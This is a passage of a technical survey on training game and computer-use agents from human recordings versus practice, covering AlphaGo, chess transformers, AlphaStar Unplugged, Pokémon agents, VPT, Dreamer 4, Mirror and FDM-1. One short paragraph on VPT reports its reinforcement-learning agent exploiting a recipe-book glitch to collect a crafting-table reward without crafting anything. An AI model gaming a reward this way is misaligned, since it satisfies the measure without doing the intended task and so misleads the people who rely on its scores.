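DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, began with a network trained to predict human moves. The network learned from about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, and it predicted the human move correctly 57% of the time. A copy then practised against earlier versions of itself and won more than 80% of its games against the original. The full program also used *search*, which means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move.

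AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, used no human games. After three days of self-play, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games for comparison. That network predicted human moves better than the self-play network did, but as with the driving networks, better prediction of people did not mean better performance, and the self-play program overtook it in strength within a day.

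In chess, a network trained only on records has reached grandmaster level against people. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, and the network learned to predict these estimates rather than the moves people had chosen. During play, it chose the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without search. It earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

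The table compares it with other programs in a tournament. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. AlphaZero is a version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same ideas.

| Program | Source of its training signal | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
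| Network by Ruoss and colleagues | Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | Self-play | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Leela, value network only | Self-play | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | Self-play | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Self-play | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | An earlier Stockfish's estimates | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The programs differ in size, training and the information they get about the game, so the table gives only a rough idea of what each kind of training achieves. It shows that passive training can produce very strong play, though here the play was weaker than that of the program that supplied the labels. Ruoss and colleagues think such training is unlikely to produce play much stronger than that program's.

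Stockfish produced the 15.3 billion estimates used as labels. Computing them would take about 24 years without parallel computation. Stockfish makes each estimate by trying out continuations under the exact rules of chess, so the network learned from the results of Stockfish's search.

Stockfish's estimates also cover moves that nobody in the records played, information that the passive Atari network lacked. This seems to matter a lot. When Ruoss and colleagues trained smaller networks on a million games, one that learned the values of all legal moves solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles, while one that learned only Stockfish's preferred move solved 65.7%. Giving every legal move a value also produces a much larger dataset, which explains part of the difference. But with equal amounts of data, the network that copied moves, and so never learned how bad the other moves were, was still about 250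 rating points behind.

The best network had trouble finishing games in which it was far ahead. Its only input is the current position, and in such positions it gives many moves an estimated chance of winning near 100%. It could therefore start on one way to checkmate, switch to another, and end up with a draw. To prevent this, the researchers let the chess engine Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network's estimates for all five were above 99% and Stockfish's own estimates confirmed this. Stockfish searches during the game, so some of the network's skill at finishing came from search.

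The network's Lichess rating was 2895 against people but 2299 against other programs. One possible reason is that people resign in lost positions, so they don't test whether the network can complete the win. Another is that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The two groups also rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable.

A better training objective can help a network learn more from the same kind of labels. *Stop Regressing* (2024) describes networks trained on Stockfish's estimates with an objective that spreads each label over neighbouring percentages. On chess puzzles, the largest network closed the gap to the version of AlphaZero that uses search. Ruoss and colleagues use this objective in the results above.

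Self-play can also produce a network that needs no search during play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level by choosing moves directly and won all five games against a person rated above 2100. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Leela's developers describe the network by Ruoss and colleagues as a distillation of a search algorithm, whereas they optimise their own for playing strength. A network can thus learn to play without search from another program's labels or from its own games.

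### StarCraft

In the strategy game StarCraft II, players command armies in real time and cannot see most of what the opponent is doing. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so no program can label them all as Stockfish labels chess moves. A learner that trains on records can learn only from what people did and who won.

In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained agents on 1.4 million StarCraft games between human players rated in the top 22%. The games contain more than 30 years of play. The agents could play the game for evaluation but could not train on data from those evaluation games. The table compares them with AlphaStar, DeepMind's earlier StarCraft program.

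| Agent | Training | Rating | Wins against the built-in bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bot | None | 1000 | 50% |
| Behavioural cloning | Human games | 1380 | 88% |
| Cloning with fine-tuning | The same, then wins by top players | 1485 | 95% |
| Best offline RL agent by rating | Human games and their outcomes | 1578 | 95% |
| AlphaStar before practice | Human games, with fine-tuning | 1545 | 94% |
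| AlphaStar after practice | The same, then RL through play | 2968 | 100% |

Offline RL scored about 200 points higher than cloning, while practice added more than 1,400 points to an AlphaStar that had begun by imitating people. The comparison is not entirely fair to passive learning, because the practice used several orders of magnitude more computing power. AlphaStar also used a separate network for each of the game's three races, whereas each newer agent had to play all three. Still, no agent trained only on records came close to the AlphaStar that had practised.

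Several standard methods of offline RL did worse than cloning. Offline Q-learning won no games against the built-in bot. Another method used search during training to improve the policy, but the policy soon narrowed to a few actions with overestimated values. Mathieu and colleagues suspect that the search had reached actions missing from the records.

The methods that worked departed only slightly from human play. Agents first learned to imitate the players and to predict who would win if people like those in the records kept playing. They then used those predictions to shift their policy towards better actions, without updating the predictions for the new policy. When researchers updated one agent's predictions to match its own changing policy, it improved at first and then got worse, but it remained stable when the predictions stayed based on human play.

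Training on only the best records worked worse than training on all of them. A cloned agent that learned from all the games won 84% of the time against the bot. One that learned only from the highest-rated players won 65%, and one that learned only from those players' wins won 51%, probably because so few games remained. Training on all the games and then fine-tuning on top players' wins worked best, raising the rate to 89%. During training, the agents also received the rating of the player they were imitating. In matches, the researchers set this input to its highest value so that the agent would play like the best players in the records.

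### Pokémon

Competitive Pokémon is another game with hidden information. Two players each bring a team of creatures and choose their moves at the same time, and neither knows the other's full team at the start. For *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected 475,000 human battles from a website that has stored them for over a decade. The site records what a spectator would see, so the researchers had to reconstruct each player's view. When a battle never revealed part of a team, they guessed it from the teams that people commonly use.

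The agents imitated the recorded decisions but gave more weight to those that seemed better than the alternatives. These agents clearly beat similar ones trained only to copy. The largest of these agents then played ranked battles against people. Its estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent was 41% to 58%, depending on the version of the game. That makes it roughly an average player among opponents who mostly know these old versions well.

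Next, the researchers let many agents play each other, added those battles to the human records, and trained new agents on the mixture. After several rounds, the chance of winning rose to between 64% and 80%, which placed the best agent in the top 10% of active players. By then the dataset held about five million records, only about a fifth of them from people.

Each training run counts as offline RL, but earlier agents had generated most of the data, so the project as a whole involved interacting with the game in a few large batches. Training on human games alone produced an average player, and adding the agents' own games made it strong.

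The choice of games to add also mattered. When an agent played realistic matches against recent versions of itself, it got much better at beating itself but improved inconsistently against people. Grigsby and colleagues found that it played as if every opponent were a copy of itself, much as driving agents trained by self-play act as if other cars drive the way they do. Adding games with deliberately unusual teams worked better. These games taught the agents more about the game without leading them to predict that people play this way. Even the strong agents sometimes made senseless choices in long battles, especially against rare teams, as one would expect if small errors compound.

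*PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a more recent agent, built for a newer version of the game. As is usual for systems that combine records and practice, it first learned to imitate the decisions in 122,804 human battles, then improved through self-play and search.

### Beating every player in the records

An imitator can sometimes play better than anyone it imitates, without rewards or practice. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in Lichess chess games, using only players rated below a set limit for each network. The networks received the moves and the result as text, but never the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Those trained with a limit of 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, but the one with a limit of 1500 did not exceed it.

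The improvement comes from a kind of majority vote. Suppose 100 players face the same position. Forty find the best move, and ten make each of six different mistakes. An imitator that copies these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time and is no better than the average player. If it instead always plays the most common move, it finds the best one every time.

A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the network favors likely moves. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves in the proportions it has learned. Closer to 0, it nearly always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues proved that exact copying cannot beat the best player in the records, assuming that each player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. The copy's expected score is then the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's. At a low temperature, the imitator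 can beat the best player if the players' mistakes are different enough. It can even outdo a single player it imitates, if that player usually knows the right move but sometimes plays at random.

Lowering the temperature helped most in a few decisive positions. For the network with the limit of 1000, it raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The network also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%. In StarCraft, Mathieu and colleagues slightly lowered the temperature of their cloned agent, and its win rate against the built-in bot also rose, from 84% to 88%.

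A majority vote removes only mistakes that differ from player to player. If sixty of the hundred players make the same mistake, the imitator makes it too. This may be why the network with the limit of 1500 failed to improve. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games varied less than those in the games of weaker players. They suggest that random errors could explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between 1500 and 2000, because players rated 2000 know things that players rated 1500 have never learned.

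The vote also cannot produce a good move that hardly anyone plays, and the researchers stress that their result is not evidence that imitators can find new solutions. AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol, the 37th of their second game, was such a move. The program estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times, so an imitator that followed the majority would not have played it. AlphaGo chose it because it could also search ahead and evaluate the resulting positions with a network trained on self-play games.

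## Minecraft from recorded video

Chess and StarCraft websites store every move, but Minecraft players mostly post video without any record of their actions. The game also has no winner whose moves a learner could favour. Learning from this material is like learning to cycle from videos of cyclists. But because Minecraft is a computer program, researchers can also let agents practise in it and measure what the practice adds.

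### The diamond task

The usual test is to find a diamond. The player starts with nothing in a new, randomly generated world made of blocks, and has to work through a chain of steps:

1. Chop trees for logs, and turn the logs into planks, sticks and a crafting table.
2. Make a wooden pickaxe and use it to mine cobblestone.
3. Make a stone pickaxe and use it to mine iron ore.
4. Build a furnace, smelt the ore and make an iron pickaxe.
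5. Dig deep underground, among lava and monsters, and mine a diamond with the iron pickaxe.

Experienced players take about 20 minutes on average to get a diamond in Minecraft, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025). The game runs at 20 steps a second, so 20 minutes is 24,000 actions. In the hardest version of the task, the agent sees only the screen and controls only a mouse and keyboard, so it has to drag items around a menu to make a tool.

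The task resembles the combination lock described earlier, because the player needs each item to get the next. Even the first log is hard to get by chance. The player has to hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row, and a policy that presses it at random half the time will do that about once in a billion billion (2⁶⁰) attempts.

Language model agents have since gone much further in Minecraft by writing code. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), four agents wrote 2,783 programs and finished the whole game in about 27 hours. They did not play from pixels with a mouse and keyboard, which is the skill the diamond task measures.

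### VPT: labelling web video and copying it

OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT), by Baker and colleagues, was the first method to reach diamond tools with a mouse and keyboard. It works in six steps:

1. Record 1,962 hours of paid players' sessions, with their actions.
2. Train an inverse dynamics model on those sessions. On play it had not seen, it identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.
3. Search the web for videos such as "minecraft survival for beginners". This produced about 270,000 hours. A filter then removed other versions of the game and any footage with logos or the player's face on the screen, which left about 70,000 hours.
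4. Label the 70,000 hours with the inverse dynamics model, and train a policy to predict the labelled actions. This took nine days on 720 GPUs.
5. Fine-tune the policy on about 3,000 hours from the first minutes of new games.
6. Let the policy practise in the game with RL.

The agent practiced only in the sixth step. It played about 1.3 million ten-minute games, more than 20 years of play, and earned a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

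The table shows how often each version obtained an item. The figures for cloning come from 1,000 hour-long games that Hafner and colleagues ran later, and those for RL from OpenAI's own ten-minute games. An agent that makes an iron pickaxe has normally made the earlier items too, so "over 80%" also applies to the items before it in the row.

| Training | Log | Crafting table | Wooden pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
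|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning on web video | 81.9% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus early-game video | 84.3% | 4.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus RL | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% | almost 20% |

The RL agent also made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games. People with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of games, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. With practice, a policy that had rarely made a crafting table came to find diamonds about as often as people did.

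When Baker and colleagues ran the same RL on a randomly initialized policy, it sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves but never learned to collect logs reliably. Starting from the policy cloned on web video, RL got as far as iron ore and furnaces but never smelted any iron. It reached diamonds only when it started from the policy that had also trained on early-game video. With these controls and this form of RL, the agent needed recordings to find its first rewards and practice to get most of the later ones.

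The agent also had to retain the skills it had copied, so a penalty during RL kept its policy close to the cloned one. Without the penalty, it learned to make planks, sticks and crafting tables, then stopped improving after about 100,000 games. Baker and colleagues think it forgot how to make a pickaxe while it was still learning to chop trees, because it had not yet been rewarded for making one.

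The cloned policy seems to have learned more than its play showed. The training videos included people smelting iron, but the policy never got as far as a furnace, so its play couldn't show whether it had learned to use one. Its play stopped improving a third of the way through training, yet policies fine-tuned from later versions kept getting better. Fine-tuning on 420 hours of paid players building a simple house, without any practice in the game, produced 213 times as many crafting tables and the policy's first wooden and stone tools. Part of the problem was therefore that the web videos show people doing all sorts of things, and nothing in the cloned policy's training made toolmaking the goal.

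Practice also taught the RL agent to exploit a glitch in the game's recipe book, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes. The glitch makes an item appear in the player's inventory without any crafting, and the agent used it to collect the reward for a crafting table. This slowed its progress, because it had no real table on which to make tools. The glitch gives ordinary players nothing, so an agent trained to imitate them would have been unlikely to learn it.

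### How Dreamer 4 works

Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind published in September 2025, practises only inside a world model, whereas VPT's agent practised in the real game. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of the recordings that OpenAI had collected from paid players. The recordings include the players' actions and a log of game events, such as mining a block of iron ore.

The system has three main parts. The *tokenizer* compresses each video frame from about 690,000 numbers to 8,192. During training, it learns to reconstruct whole frames from versions with up to 90% of the picture hidden.

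The *dynamics model* predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions. It learns by removing noise. Write z for the real compressed frame, ε for random noise and τ for a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the two:

z̃ = τz + (1 − τ)ε.

At τ = 0 the mixture z̃ is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the real frame. The model f receives the mixture, the earlier frames and the actions a, and tries to recover z. In simplified form, its error is

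(0.9τ + 0.1) × ‖f(z̃, τ, a) − z‖²,

where the double bars stand for the distance between the guess and the real frame. The factor in front gives less weight to very noisy mixtures, from which the model can learn little. To generate a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up in stages. This normally takes 64 stages or more, but Dreamer 4 also learns to take large steps that end where two smaller ones would, so it needs only four. It can therefore run at 21 frames a second on one GPU, slightly faster than the game itself.

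The third part consists of small networks, or *heads*, which read the dynamics model's internal state. The researchers give the model a task, such as mining iron ore, and train a policy head and a reward head to maximise

Σ log p(aₜ₊ₙ | hₜ) + Σ log p(rₜ₊ₙ | hₜ).

Here hₜ is the model's summary of the history and the task at step t, a is the player's action and r is the reward for completing the task. Both sums cover the current step and the next eight. The sum over actions is ordinary behavioural cloning, and the sum over rewards teaches the system to recognise success.

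The heads receive the task as input, but the part that predicts video does not. Otherwise the world model could learn that players trying to mine iron usually find some, and then predict iron regardless of what the agent did. This is the same kind of mistake as relying on the brake light to predict braking.

### Practising inside the model

After this, the policy starts to practise. The system takes a moment from the recordings, lets the policy choose an action, generates the next frame, scores it with the reward head, and repeats. A further head learns to estimate the value of each situation, and training combines its estimates with the predicted rewards:

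Rₜ = rₜ + γ × [(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁].

Rₜ is the estimated total reward from step t on, rₜ is the predicted reward at that step, and vₜ is the value head's estimate. The discount factor γ is 0.997, and λ controls how much weight the imagined future gets relative to the value head's estimate. If Rₜ is higher than vₜ, the action turned out better than expected.

Training then adjusts the policy π to make the following sum as small as possible:

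½ × (average of log π over actions that went worse than expected)
− ½ × (average of log π over actions that went at least as well as expected)
+ 0.3 × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first two lines make bad actions rarer and good ones more common. The last line keeps the policy close to π₀, a frozen copy of the cloned policy. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If π always takes a certain action in some situation and π₀ takes it half the time, the KL is ln 2, or about 0.7. If π₀ takes it once in a thousand times, the KL is ln 1000, or about 6.9. An action that π₀ rarely takes therefore needs a high expected reward to become common under π.

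VPT used a similar penalty to stop its agent from forgetting. In Dreamer 4, the penalty also protects the policy from the world model's mistakes about actions that players rarely take. The offline methods in StarCraft similarly improved on human play by staying close to it.

### What the imagined practice added

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games. None had practised in the real game.

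| Agent | Crafting table | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT without RL | 4.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning from scratch | 93.5% | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Cloning from Gemma 3 | 97.2% | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Cloning from the world model | 99.1% | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 | 98.5% | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The agents in the last two rows share the same world model, recordings and tasks, and differ only in imagination training. Practice inside the model made little difference to the early items, which cloning already obtained in nearly every game. It raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and produced the only diamonds. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful games from 17 minutes to just over 13. Imagination training favors speed because discounted rewards are worth more when they come sooner, while cloning gives the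 agent no reason to be faster than the people it copies.

The agent found diamonds in seven of a thousand games, so its true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 1.4%. The difference from cloning is still probably real, because if the two agents were equally good, all seven diamonds would go to just one of them less than 2% of the time.

Learning to predict video helped even before the policy practised. A policy built on the world model made more iron pickaxes than one built on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images with far more data and computing power than Dreamer 4. A policy trained from scratch by cloning made hardly any. That comparison is less clean, because this policy saw only the segments in which a player completed one of the tasks, while the world model learned from all the recordings.

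The comparison with VPT is even looser. Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 beat VPT with a hundredth of the data, but they count all 270,000 hours of web video. VPT trained on the 70,000 hours that remained after filtering, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4 also had the players' real actions instead of inferred ones, sharper images and a task at each stage.

### What "purely offline" still includes

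Dreamer 4 counts as offline learning because its policy never trained in the real game. But it had several kinds of help that ordinary videos would not provide.

The list of subgoals was probably the agent's largest source of outside help. Someone who knew the game wrote the list, and during each test the agent received its 25 instructions in a fixed order, starting with 10 logs and 20 planks and ending with diamonds. Hafner and colleagues also used cloning alone to train a policy on the same world model without task instructions. It made a stone pickaxe in 38.4% of games and an iron pickaxe in 0.1%, compared with 89.4% and 16.9% for the version with instructions. The instructions raised the success rate for iron pickaxes more than imagination training did.

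The subgoals also made the imagined practice possible. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward that comes 17 seconds later keeps about 37% of its value. The reward for a diamond 24,000 steps away would keep less than one part in 10³¹, too little to train the policy. The world model's memory also covers only 9.6 seconds of play. The agent learned to complete short tasks well, and the plan connecting them came from the list of subgoals.

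Hafner and colleagues derived the rewards from the event log, using it to mark when a player completed any of 20 tasks. Half of the training sequences came from the marked segments. A game can log such events automatically, but for a video of someone cooking or repairing a bicycle, someone would have to mark the successes by hand or train a model to recognise them.

The instructions also require some way to tell, during play, when the agent has finished a step. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* points out that the Dreamer 4 paper doesn't explain how Dreamer 4 does this, and that some steps, such as using a stone pickaxe, don't show up in the inventory.

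Finally, the recordings came from people who could already find diamonds. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* reports 9.5 hours of play leading up to a diamond in a largely overlapping set of recordings. That is a small share of the total, but it includes many examples of players reaching a diamond. Dreamer 4 became faster and more reliable at a chain of steps that people had shown it, and the experiment does not test whether it could have discovered the chain itself.

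### How many action labels a world model needs

Because labelled play is expensive to collect, Hafner and colleagues tested how many hours of it a world model needs. They trained Dreamer 4's world model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the actions for only some of those hours, then measured how well it predicted the result of a given series of actions. They scored accuracy on a scale from 0%, for a model trained without any actions, to 100%, for a model trained with all of them.

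| Training data with actions | Pixel accuracy | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Ordinary world only, tested in the Nether and the End | 76% | 80% |

When only 100 hours of the video, about 4% of the total, had action labels, the model was nearly as accurate as when all of it did. The model seems to learn how the game works mainly from the video, and to need the labels only to learn which key causes which change.

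The last row describes a harder test. Minecraft has two other dimensions, the Nether, full of lava and red rock, and the End, a yellow landscape with black towers. The model was trained on video of both, but its action labels came only from the ordinary world, and it still predicted the effects of actions in the other two fairly well. The video was necessary. In an earlier experiment, a model trained without footage of the Nether generated poor video of it.

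These tests measure pictures over 16 steps, or less than a second of play. They don't show that an agent could learn to find diamonds from 100 hours of labels, because the Dreamer 4 agent that found them had the actions for all its recordings. An inverse dynamics model can also supply missing labels for the policy. Baker and colleagues found that theirs needed at least ten hours of labelled play before a policy trained on its labels could craft anything. The benefit levelled off at about 100 hours, which would have cost around $2,000. They suggested the same approach for desktop software, which also appears in much unlabelled video.

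Results outside Minecraft are similar. *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (2025) describes a world model that learns its own codes for the actions in unlabelled video, then uses a few labelled examples to match those codes to real controls. On simulated control tasks with offline RL, it performed well with about a tenth of the labelled data that comparable methods needed. Large projects still use labels, though. Pan-4B, a Minecraft agent from 2026, learned from 500,000 hours of internet video and then trained on 2,000 hours of labelled play.

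Hafner and colleagues also trained the world model on 180 hours of recordings from a real robot arm. People could then steer the simulated arm to pick up objects, flip over a bowl or move a towel, and the predicted results looked physically accurate. The recordings included human demonstrations and a partly trained robot's failures, such as failed grasps. But nobody trained a policy inside this model, so the test measured only prediction and not robot skill, which is a harder problem for world models.

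### Diamonds without any human recordings

An earlier system in the same series had already found diamonds by practice alone. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe, also trains its policy inside a world model, but it gathers its own data:

1. The agent plays the real game.
2. The world model learns from that play to predict what follows each action, including rewards.
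3. The policy practises inside the world model, 16 steps at a time, while a second network, the critic, estimates the rewards beyond that point.
4. The improved policy plays the real game, and the cycle continues.

This loop corrects the world model's mistakes, much as the active Atari network could correct its overestimates by acting on them. DreamerV3's training can therefore encourage exploration by rewarding the policy for keeping its choices varied. Dreamer 4 has no such loop, so its training penalises the policy for straying from human play.

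Every DreamerV3 agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. That is less than the 2,541 hours of recordings behind Dreamer 4, but DreamerV3's task was easier. The agent could read its inventory directly and make a tool with a single command, and blocks broke faster. It also earned a reward for each of the 12 items on the way to a diamond. Each agent trained on one GPU for nine days.

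DreamerV3's results also aren't comparable with Dreamer 4's 0.7%, because an agent counted as successful if it found a single diamond in any of its games. Each game lasted at most 36,000 steps, so each agent played at least 2,700 games. DreamerV3 shows that RL from scratch can complete the whole chain when the controls are simpler. VPT's attempt from scratch failed, but it used a different algorithm as well as the full controls, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the failure.

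### More diamonds without rewards

In October 2026, *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* reported a much better offline result without RL. Its system, Mirror, divides the work differently from Dreamer 4. A video model uses the recent frames to generate a short clip of what a good player would do next. An inverse dynamics model then infers the key presses and mouse movements that would produce that clip. After the agent acts, the video model generates a new plan from the resulting frames, so the system can respond when a plan goes wrong.

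Mirror, using an inverse dynamics model trained on about 3,000 hours of labelled play, found a diamond in seven of 128 hour-long games (5.5%), compared with seven of 1,000 games (0.7%) for Dreamer 4. Mirror's rate is uncertain, perhaps 2% to 11%, but clearly higher than Dreamer 4's. Passive prediction can therefore get further than practice in a learned simulator, at least when the predictor is good enough.

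The reason Mirror did better is less clear. Its developers credit the division of labour, which lets the video model learn both what to do and how the world responds from video without action labels. But the systems differ in other ways. Mirror's video model has 14 billion parameters and began as NVIDIA's Cosmos3, which had already learned from a vast amount of other video, while Dreamer 4 has two billion parameters and was trained from scratch. Mirror also used a hand-written program that read the agent's inventory and health and worked backwards from the diamond to choose the next subgoal. Without this program, the video model could not plan over a whole hour. The researchers also used the event logs to find training clips for each of 16 subgoals.

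Mirror needs neither such a program nor an event log for tasks that last a few minutes and have no obvious score, such as making a beautiful waterfall and taking a picture of it. For these, the video model trained on recordings of people doing each task. In 11 test worlds, the offline version found a cave ten times and made a waterfall five times. A VPT policy fine-tuned by cloning found a cave three times and never made a waterfall. Neither succeeded at building an animal pen or a village house.

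The developers also trained a version of Mirror without any labelled actions. Its inverse dynamics model started with random guesses and learned from 140 hours of the agent's own attempts to follow the generated clips. This version made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of games but found no diamonds. After the same amount of play, DreamerV3, which had rewards and easier controls, made an iron pickaxe in 1.7% of games. When the researchers scored Mirror under DreamerV3's stricter rules, which ended games after 30 minutes or at the first death, its rate was 8.6%.

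To find out what held this version back, they replaced the video model with an expert policy that played ahead in a copy of the game. The agent saw the resulting frames but not the expert's actions. It found its first diamonds after about 80 hours of practice, so it could learn the controls well enough when the plans were good. With the video model's plans, its clumsy early actions often led it into situations that human players rarely face. The later stages had only a few hours of footage each, and the video model had seen too little of how people recover from such situations.

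## Computer use from screen recordings

A *computer-use agent* reads the screen and operates ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard. Screen recordings suit the labelling method that Baker and colleagues introduced at scale in Minecraft, because most actions leave visible traces. If a K appears in a text box, someone probably pressed K, and the cursor shows where the mouse went. The agent also uses the same controls as the people in the recordings, which avoids the mismatch between a human wrist and a robot gripper.

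Some actions are harder to see in a recording. Copying a passage, for example, changes nothing on the screen until the person pastes it, perhaps minutes later. An inverse dynamics model can still label the copying correctly if it can look far enough ahead.

### How FDM-1 works

Standard Intelligence, a six-person company in San Francisco, presented FDM-1 in February 2026. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes three stages of training:

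1. Train an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings with action labels from contractors.
2. Use it to label a collection of 11 million hours of screen video.
3. Train FDM-1 on part of that collection to predict the next action from the earlier frames and actions.

Eleven million hours is more than 1,200 years of video. FDM stands for "forward dynamics model", which usually means a model that predicts the next observation. FDM-1 instead predicts the next action, so it is a policy trained by behavioural cloning.

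The inverse dynamics model in the first stage receives all the frames of a clip at once, with the actions hidden. It predicts every action, keeps its most confident predictions, and uses them to predict the rest. It can therefore label an obvious paste first, then use that label to identify the copy that must have come before it.

Long tasks also require a long memory. VPT's Minecraft policy processed only six seconds of play at a time, but the next step in designing a machine part may depend on a decision made an hour earlier. Standard Intelligence estimates that conventional models of images and text use a million *tokens*, the units a model processes, for one minute of video at 30 frames a second. Its own video encoder fits about an hour and 40 minutes of video into the same number of tokens. The encoder has to compress an almost empty screen heavily while keeping a page of small text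 readable.

Each FDM-1 action is a key press or release, a scroll, or a slight mouse movement between frames. The model sorts horizontal and vertical mouse movements into 49 size ranges each, with narrower ranges for smaller movements. During training, it also predicts where the next click will land, which makes the path of the mouse more accurate.

FDM-1 is a useful case for judging what a model can learn from recordings because it did not start from an existing language model, so its skill with a mouse can't come from such a model's earlier training. It doesn't reason in words before it acts, though it did learn some language from training on about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts.

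### What FDM-1 can do

Standard Intelligence compared training on contractors' labels with training on machine-labelled video, testing each checkpoint with 5,000 attempts per task. The machine-labelled data produced better results at hitting targets with the mouse, manipulating interface elements and remembering symbols. Performance on typing and verbal tasks also improved, but more slowly than with the contractors' data, which the company attributes to errors in the machine-generated labels.

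These results suggest that a large amount of imperfectly labelled video can be more useful than a smaller amount of accurately labelled video, at least for mouse control. The contractor runs also ended sooner because the model had started to repeat the data. More video might therefore help even if its labels are no better.

The company also demonstrated FDM-1 on three tasks. It made a gear in the 3D design program Blender by pulling out faces of a polygon. It found a bug in a mock banking app by visiting as many states of the app as possible. After fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data, it steered a real car around a block in San Francisco with the arrow keys.

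The gear demonstration used virtual machines that developers can copy partway through a task, so that an agent can make many attempts from the same point. A clip of a successful attempt therefore doesn't show how often the agent succeeds. Finding bugs is also a forgiving task, since an agent can make many useless attempts and still find one.

For the car, FDM-1 started at 50% accuracy in predicting whether the driver would press left, right or neither. A version not trained on internet video did significantly worse. Guessing randomly among the three options would be right a third of the time, and always choosing the most common one could do better. As in the experiments with Grand Theft Auto V, accuracy at predicting a driver's actions is weak evidence of driving ability. The company doesn't report how often a person had to take over.

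The policy may be sensitive to unfamiliar conditions. FDM-1 had not encountered lag in training, so the engineers made the environment more like the recordings by cutting the delay between capturing the screen and acting to 11 milliseconds. An agent that practised with lag could have learned to cope with it.

The biggest omission is a public benchmark score, which would allow comparison with other agents. Standard Intelligence can run more than a million attempts an hour in its virtual machines, but it has published only trends on its internal tests and no success rates for the demonstrations.

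FDM-1 seems to have no public successor as of early December 2026. Its developer, Standard Intelligence, raised $75 million in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Standard Intelligence raises $75M to develop efficient computer use models* (2026). In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, the company predicts that training on more video will lead to superhuman performance on general computer tasks. It also plans research on models that explore and build skills in new environments, which it calls a substantial shift from current training. The company apparently expects recordings to be enough for ordinary software, but not for exploring and building skills in new environments.

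### Mining tutorial videos

Two research groups have tested smaller versions of the idea on public benchmarks. The main benchmark is OSWorld, in which an agent has to complete 369 tasks on a live Ubuntu desktop and a program checks each result. OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version.

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu et al., 2025) collected about 10,000 hours of YouTube tutorials. A cursor detector cut out slides and talking heads, which left 7,377 hours. One model then identified when each action happened and what type it was, and a second filled in details such as where the person clicked or what they typed. Both were trained on recordings with logged mouse and keyboard events. GPT-5 then wrote a short explanation of each step, based on the screen, the action and what the presenter was saying. This produced 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos.

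The models missed or mislabelled many actions. On held-out recordings, the first model found 76% of clicks but only 8% of individual key presses, which often change little on the screen. It found about 70% of all actions, both in these recordings and in a check on new YouTube videos. People checked 500 of the second model's outputs and judged 66% correct. These rates suggest that fewer than half of the actions in a typical video were labelled correctly (0.70 × 0.66 = 0.46).

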